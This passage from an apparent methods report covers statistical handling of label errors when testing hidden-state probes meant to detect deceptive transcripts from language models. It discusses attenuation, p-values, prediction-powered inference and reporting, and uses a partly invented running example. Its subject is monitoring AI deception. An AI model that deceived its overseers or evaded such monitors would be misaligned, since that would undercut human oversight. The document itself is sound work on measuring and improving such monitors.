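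The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes part of the *Science* article. Loken and Gelman had simulated studies with and without measurement error, and found that in some settings the estimates with error were larger more than half the time. In *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023), Schimmack doubts the simulation code, which a doctoral student also questioned. Gelman published the student's concerns on his blog and asked whether the paper contained a mistake. *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) reports that the simulation confused sampling error with measurement error, and that measurement error shrank estimates as usual when it was held constant.

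Schimmack's objection is consistent with the attenuation formulas earlier in this report, but it doesn't justify the researcher's reasoning. Random errors shrink the average estimate, while selecting significant results inflates the estimates that people see. In the example above, label errors removed 2 points and selection added more than 20.

Replications show this inflation of estimates in real data. In an abstract posted by Gelman, Shravan Vasishth and colleagues describe six attempts to replicate published language-processing experiments, with 168 participants in total. The original estimates were so noisy that even non-significant results were fully compatible with them. A larger study with 100 participants gave a smaller and less noisy estimate.

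### What p-values look like when an effect is real

Bogdan offers a rough check on borderline results. If a study has 80% power, only 26% of its significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and about 40% should be below 0.001. The table gives the same distribution as shares of all studies, including those with nonsignificant results.

| p-value | Real effect, 80% power | No effect |
|---|---|---|
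| Below 0.001 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 28% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 21% | 4% |
| Above 0.05 | 20% | 95% |

Suppose researchers test 1,000 probes, of which 100 work. About 21 of the working probes and 36 of the useless ones will have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so most positive results in that range will be false. Below 0.001, there will be 31 working probes and about one useless one. The figure of 100 is invented, and the odds are better for a hypothesis that was more plausible before the test, but a p-value of 0.025 is still weak evidence for a surprising claim.

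Bogdan also cites replication attempts in psychology, where results with p at or below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. The rates may be different in interpretability. When small changes in the analysis move a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, he advises collecting more data or treating the finding as fake. Calling the finding fake is too harsh for the running study, where even the least favourable relabelling leaves an estimate of 30 points. "Unconfirmed" would be fairer.

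Even a real effect will often fail to reach significance when a study is repeated at the same size. If the true effect equals the estimate, a result with p = 0.025 has about a 61% chance of being significant again, and a result with p = 0.05 has a 50% chance. The true effect is usually smaller than a significant estimate, so the real chances are lower.

### A study that disclosed its label errors

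Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, provide a good example of how to report label errors. They studied two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. When the model got an answer wrong, they restarted it from several points in its written reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three types of failure:

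- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even from the start.
- In a near miss, it could still succeed from every point they tested.
- In the third type, which they call a PIT, it could succeed until some step in the reasoning and almost never after that.

A probe trained on activations predicted whether the final answer was correct. It "missed" a wrong answer if it gave that answer at least a 50% chance of being right. In the larger model, it missed 79.7% of capability gaps and 81.5% of PITs but only 46.6% of near misses.

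The automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, such as "true" when the reference answer was "yes". The team reported the main results with the original labels and gave the corrected figures in an appendix. The miss rate for capability gaps fell from 0.797 to 0.779, the largest change they report, and the rate for PITs fell from 0.815 to 0.800. A fall makes sense, because a probe that is confident in a correct answer hasn't missed an error. The probe had missed capability gaps about 33 percentage points more often than near misses, and a correction of under 2 points hardly changes that difference.

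Another result in the same paper was much closer to a threshold. The team trained a classifier to tell capability gaps from PITs, and decided in advance that its AUROC had to be 0.05 higher than that of the best method without access to the model's internals. The lead was 0.055 in the larger model, which passed, and 0.049 in the smaller one, which failed. The team then removed every problem whose label might be wrong.

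| Smaller model | Problems | Classifier AUROC | Best baseline AUROC | Lead | Repetitions with a lead of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1,722 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.049 | 3 of 6 |
| Suspect labels removed | 1,294 | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.065 | 6 of 6 |

The classifier's score fell when problems were removed to clean the labels, and its lead grew only because the baseline's score fell more. The larger lead therefore doesn't establish that cleaner labels revealed the effect. Subhnil and colleagues offer two explanations that their analysis can't distinguish. The wording of a question may reveal which answers the grader tends to get wrong, in which case the baseline had been benefiting from label errors. Or the wording may identify some real capability gaps, in which case the removal took out problems on which the baseline was legitimately good. They kept the original verdict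 that the smaller model did not meet the margin.

That was the right decision, although the failure means little. The lead fell short of the 0.05 margin by 0.001, while reordering the rows of the data moved a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01. In all six repetitions, the 95% interval for the lead under the original labels contained 0.05, so the data couldn't show whether the true lead was above or below the margin.

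Removing doubtful cases can also make a result less certain without overturning it. The team had set a minimum of 0.08 for the difference in miss rates between PITs and near misses after adjusting for features such as length and difficulty. In the smaller model, the interval was 0.012 to 0.064, clearly below the minimum. When they removed every problem with a yes/no or letter answer, they lost 47% of the wrong answers, and the interval widened to 0.009 to 0.085, which includes the minimum. The remaining data measure the effect less precisely, so the wider interval isn't evidence that the effect is bigger.

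### Evidence that a correction revealed a real effect

Correcting labels can reveal a real effect, because random errors hide differences. But a p-value that fell below 0.05 after the correction is not enough to show that the effect is real.

The size of the change is a useful check. If the labeling errors are random, correcting them should on average only undo the attenuation. Suppose 200 transcripts are labeled "deceptive" and 200 "honest", and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. If the true difference in the probe's flag rate is 35 points, correcting the labels should add about 7 points to the measured difference. The corrections could add at most 20 points, if the probe had flagged every transcript that moved to "deceptive" and none that moved to "honest". A change close to that maximum suggests that the rereader knew the probe's scores or that the original errors had a pattern.

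The relabelled transcripts are also a small test of the probe. In this example, 20 change from honest to deceptive and 20 from deceptive to honest. If the reader was blind to the scores and the probe works, the probe should have flagged about 14 of the 20 relabelled as deceptive and 7 of the 20 relabelled as honest. These counts match those of the running study, so the p-value is the same borderline 0.056. Even 40 corrections therefore provide only modest evidence, and a single one provides almost none.

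The most convincing evidence comes from new transcripts. The researcher fixes the corrected definition, the probe and its threshold, then collects new transcripts and has someone label them without seeing the scores. The 40-point difference that the correction produced is probably too high to use for choosing the new sample size. If the difference appears again and is large enough to matter, with an interval that excludes zero, the original label errors were probably masking a real difference. If new transcripts aren't available, the researcher can redraw the doubtful labels many times from estimated error rates, which at least shows how much the result depends on them.

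An effect can be said to have gone only if the confidence interval excludes every difference large enough to matter. If a probe needs a difference of at least 20 percentage points to be useful as a monitor, flag rates of 50% and 48% in groups of 500 rule out a useful difference, because the interval is −4 to 8 points. In groups of 20, the same two-point difference would have an interval of about −29 to 33 points, which includes differences large enough for the probe to be useful.

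## Adjusting for remaining label errors and reporting the result

Even careful readers leave some labels wrong, and rereading many thousands of transcripts is impractical. If the errors are random and researchers know roughly how common they are, they can calculate a correction for the average effect.

### Dividing by the attenuation factor

Random errors multiply the expected difference by the attenuation factor a, so the simplest correction divides by it. With 10% of labels wrong in each group of the running example, a is 0.8 and

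$$\text{corrected difference} = \frac{\text{observed difference}}{a} = \frac{35}{0.8} \approx 44 \text{ points}$$

The two flag rates can also be corrected separately. If r_D and r_H are the observed rates in the "deceptive" and "honest" groups, the estimated rates for truly deceptive and truly honest transcripts are

$$\hat\mu_D = \frac{(1-\beta)\,r_D-\alpha\,r_H}{a}, \qquad \hat\mu_H = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,r_H-\beta\,r_D}{a}$$

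Here these are 74% and 31%, where the observed rates were 70% and 35%.

Dividing the difference by a known factor increases its standard error in the same proportion, from 14.8 to 18.5 points. The 95% interval changes from (6, 64) to about (8, 80). The estimate is still 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the p-value doesn't change. The correction adjusts the estimated size of the effect but adds no evidence that the effect exists. Correcting the difference but keeping the old standard error would wrongly give p = 0.003.

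### Uncertainty about the error rate

Researchers usually know the error rate only from an audit. Suppose a careful reader checks 20 other transcripts labelled by the same procedure and finds 2 errors. The exact 95% interval for the error rate is about 1% to 32%. If both groups have the same error rate, the corrected difference ranges from 36 to 96 points, without counting sampling error in the 40 transcripts. At 96 points, the probe would have to flag nearly every deceptive transcript and only 5% of honest ones.

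If each group has its own audit, an approximate standard error that includes both kinds of uncertainty is

$$SE_{\text{corrected}} \approx \frac{1}{a}\sqrt{SE^2 + \left(\frac{D_{\text{obs}}}{a}\right)^2\left[\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}+\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m}\right]}$$

where D_obs is the observed difference and m is the number of labels checked in each group. The table uses the running example's flag rates and 10% errors.

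| Transcripts in the study | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, 20 labels checked per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| 400 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 4,000 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

With 40 transcripts, sampling error is so large that the audit's imprecision hardly matters. With 4,000, the audit's imprecision is the main source of uncertainty, and adding more transcripts can't bring the standard error below about 5 points.

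The p-value for "no difference" should still come from the original table, since random errors don't create a difference where none exists.

### Redrawing the labels

Dividing works for a simple difference. For a more complicated analysis, such as a regression that controls for transcript length, the researcher can instead redraw the labels many times and rerun the analysis each time. Epidemiologists do this when patients misreport what they drank or which treatment they received.

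Flipping every label with the same 10% chance is a mistake, because it adds new errors to the old ones and reduces the average difference from 35 points to 28. The chance that a label is wrong depends on whether the probe flagged the transcript. If the probe works, a transcript labelled "deceptive" that it didn't flag is more likely to be mislabelled than one it flagged. With 10% errors in each group and the corrected flag rates above, the chances are as follows.

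| Label | Probe | Transcripts | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | Flagged | 14 | 4% |
| "Deceptive" | Not flagged | 6 | 23% |
| "Honest" | Flagged | 7 | 21% |
| "Honest" | Not flagged | 13 | 4% |

For example, the second row is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\hat\mu_H)}{\alpha(1-\hat\mu_H)+(1-\alpha)(1-\hat\mu_D)} = \frac{0.069}{0.300} = 0.23$$

The full procedure is:

1. Draw an error rate for each group from a distribution that reflects the audit. For 2 errors in 20 checks, this can be a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 2 and 1 + 18.
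2. Resample the transcripts with replacement within each labelled group, and calculate the corrected flag rates from the resample. If a rate falls below 0% or above 100%, go back to step 1.
3. Use these rates to calculate the four chances in the table.
4. Go back to the original 40 transcripts and flip each label with its own chance.
5. Calculate the new difference and its standard error, and add a random normal error of that size.
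6. Repeat all of this 10,000 times. Report the median, with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Steps 2 and 5 account for sampling error. With the error rates fixed at 10%, flipping labels alone would put about 95% of the differences between 26 and 62 points, an interval far too narrow to report. Adding sampling error widens it to roughly 8 to 80, as with division. Redrawing therefore adds nothing to what division provides for a plain difference between two groups.

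Medical studies follow the same pattern. *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* calculates the chance of a wrong label separately for patients and controls, as the table above does for flagged and unflagged transcripts. The counts can be as small as in a probing study: *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* redraws the pesticide exposure of 24 exposed and 8 unexposed cases. If a researcher has only a published interval for label accuracy, *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood* gives formulas for converting it to a Beta distribution. Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025) review the available software in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*.

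Redrawing assumes that the audited error rates apply to the transcripts in the study. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention* studied people in Vancouver but took its error rates from a sample in Toronto, where the rates may have been different. That risk is probably greater for a probing study that borrows a judge's error rates from another dataset. The simulated labels also aren't the true labels, as *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* stresses, and even 10,000 redraws add no information about any individual transcript.

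### Combining a few reference labels with many machine labels

Suppose a judge model labels 1,000 transcripts and calls 300 of them deceptive. Careful readers and the judge both label a separate random sample of 40. The readers find 10 deceptive transcripts. The judge flags 9 of those and 4 honest ones, for a total of 13. We want to estimate how often the model that produced the transcripts really deceives.

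Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine labels and subtract their average error, which they estimate from the reference labels:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on the large set} - \text{average of (judge − reference) on the small set}$$

The judge's rate is 30%, and on the small set it exceeds the readers' by 3/40, or 7.5 points. The estimate is 22.5%. Its standard error is

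$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of (judge − reference)}}{n}+\frac{\text{variance of judge's labels}}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.119}{40}+\frac{0.21}{1000}} \approx 0.057$$

The 40 reference labels alone would give an estimate of 10/40, or 25%, with a standard error of 6.8 points. The combined estimate is more precise because the judge's errors vary less from transcript to transcript than the labels do. If the judge had been wrong on 10 of the 40, five in each direction, the combined estimate's standard error would be 8.0 points, and the researcher would do better to use the reference labels alone.

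A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{reference rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the large set} - \text{judge's rate on the small set})$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the reference labels. The researcher can choose the value in between that gives the smallest variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased.

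The alternative is the older method of correcting for error rates. When the judge's label is the outcome, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

where p̂ is the judge's rate, q₁ is the share of deceptive transcripts it recognises, and q₀ is the share of honest ones it recognises. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Its denominator is the attenuation factor for a judged outcome, and it is also known as Youden's J.

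| Method | Estimated deception rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30.0% | 1.4 |
| 40 reference labels alone | 25.0% | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 21.7% | 7.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22.5% | 5.7 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.63 | 23.4% | 4.9 |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest standard error, but that error ignores the judge's bias. The PPI++ estimate is about as precise as one from 77 reference labels alone, so using the judge nearly doubles the effective number of labels from the readers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and the example is consistent with that result.

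Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025) nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it stays unbiased when the reference set has a different mix of categories from the large set. Someone who studies rare deception may well want a reference set in which half the examples are deceptive. With the judge above, prediction-powered inference without reweighting would then subtract only 1.7 points and give an estimate of about 28%. Rogan–Gladen would still be right on average in large samples if the judge's two error rates were the same in both sets.

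All of these estimate a single rate. To compare a probe's flag rates, the researcher can use

$$\text{flag rate among deceptive transcripts} = \frac{\text{share both flagged and deceptive}}{\text{share deceptive}}$$

and apply prediction-powered inference to the top and bottom separately, then do the same for honest transcripts.

### Very few reference labels

Prediction-powered inference in its usual form relies on the normal approximation, which fails with only a few labels. If a researcher has 10 reference labels and the judge gets all 10 right, the estimated variance of its errors is zero, and the formula gives a 95% interval of 27% to 33%. But 10 correct labels are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time would get all 10 right 35% of the time, so such falsely narrow intervals would be common.

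Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that don't need the normal approximation, but these tend to be wide. The proof that the PPI++ estimate is unbiased requires a λ that doesn't depend on the reference labels, but researchers normally choose λ from those same few labels. With 10 or 20 reference labels, an exact interval from those labels alone is safer.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers as correct. Even with unlimited machine labels, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 reference labels. This case requires relatively few because the corrected accuracy is zero, so the interval can't extend below the estimate. If the judge had marked half of the answers as correct, the same formula would require nearly 900 reference labels.

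### Systematic errors

Dividing by the attenuation factor can make a false gap larger. In the earlier "secretly" example, the measured gap was 24 points and the true gap was zero. With 20% of the labels wrong in each group, the correction turns 24 points into 24/0.6 = 40. Redrawing the labels would also give results centred on 40, because both methods assume that label errors are random.

Prediction-powered inference can correct for this judge's errors. The readers' labels on a random sample would show that those errors correlate with the probe's flags, and the corrected gap would centre on zero. The method needs no assumption about the judge, but it needs correct reference labels and a properly drawn sample. If the readers share a flawed definition, the method will reproduce their mistake with a narrower interval. Most work on evaluating AI with this method assumes that earlier results play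 no part in choosing which items to label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Sending only surprising transcripts to the readers breaks that assumption.

Comparisons are especially vulnerable to label errors when a judge is better at grading one group than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to useless.

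| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate reference labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled a result that was already in the wrong direction. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and even its interval missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the reference labels, so an unlucky draw of reference questions could explain the miss.

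A steering study could fail in the same way if the judge is less accurate on steered text, so the researcher needs reference labels from both conditions. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between them, with intervals. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, a shared correction can create a false lead when two groups are nearly tied. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal but the correction gave Qwen a significant lead.

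### How large an error would remove the effect

If the researcher can't rule out systematic errors, it helps to calculate how many it would take to explain the difference. In the running example, the errors that inflate the difference are labels that wrongly agree with the probe. These are honest transcripts that were flagged and labelled "deceptive", and deceptive transcripts that were not flagged and were labelled "honest". Each mislabelled transcript of either kind adds about 5 points to the difference.

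| Wrong labels that agree with the probe | Difference after correcting them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 points |
| 2 | 25 points |
| 4 | 15 points |
| 6 | 5 points |
| 7 | 0 points |

Seven wrong labels out of 40 would remove the effect if all seven agreed with the probe. (This differs from the fragility index, which counts the changes needed to cross a significance threshold.) Seven is 17.5% of the labels, and the audit that found 2 errors in 20 can't exclude an error rate that high. But if 4 of the 40 labels were wrong at random, we would expect only about one to agree with the probe, because a working probe contradicts most wrong labels. An audit should therefore record whether each wrong label agrees with the probe. If most of them do, the errors are probably systematic, although two errors are too few to tell.

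The same reasoning can be applied in reverse to a weak result. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* calculates how many people in the comparison group would need to have unrecorded stress for the data to be compatible with real effects of three stated sizes. Suppose a large probing study finds a difference of 8 points, and 20 would be useful. For random errors to shrink 20 points to 8, a must be 0.4, which means 30% of the labels in each group are wrong. If an audit has ruled out error rates above 5%, random label errors can't explain why the difference is 8 points rather than 20.

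When the researcher doesn't know what kind of errors to expect, it makes sense to repeat the analysis under several assumptions and report all the results. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* does this with one scenario for random errors and two for systematic ones.

### What to report

- The unit of analysis, the number of independent examples, and how many runs each scenario had.
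- The definition behind the labels, who applied it, what they could see, and the count for each combination of the two readers' answers.
- Which data the researcher used to choose the layer, threshold and token.
- The raw counts in each group, so that readers can redo the test.
- The difference with its interval, the name of the test, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
- Results under the original and the corrected labels side by side, as Subhnil and colleagues gave them, and whether anyone changed a label after seeing the results.
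- The number of reference labels, how the researcher chose them, and how many errors of each kind they revealed in each group.
- Any corrected estimate next to the uncorrected one, with the method and the sources of uncertainty that its interval includes.
- How many wrong labels in the worst direction would remove the effect.
- Anything that can no longer be checked. Subhnil and colleagues say that they didn't keep the script that generated their repeated attempts, and that they can't recover the random seed.

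If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable number.

With invented details where the running example left gaps, a report of the 40 transcripts could read:

The study tested a probe on 40 transcripts, one from each of 40 scenarios. Two readers who couldn't see the probe's output labelled every transcript for known falsehoods. They disagreed on 6 of the 40 (Cohen's kappa 0.70), and a third reader decided those cases, which gave 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts. The probe's layer and threshold were chosen on separate data. The probe flagged 14 of 20 deceptive transcripts (70%) and 7 of 20 honest ones (35%), a difference of 35 percentage points (95% Bayesian interval 3 to 58; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.056). A more careful reading of 20 other transcripts labelled in the same way found 2 wrong labels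 (10%, exact 95% interval 1% to 32%). If such errors are random and equally common in both groups, the difference under correct labels would be about 44 points (36 to 96 across the audit's interval), not counting sampling error in the probe's results. Seven wrong labels that all agree with the probe would remove the difference, and that error rate is within the audit's interval. The result suggests that the probe responds to known falsehoods in these scenarios, but it is too imprecise to show whether the difference reaches the 20 points a monitor would need.
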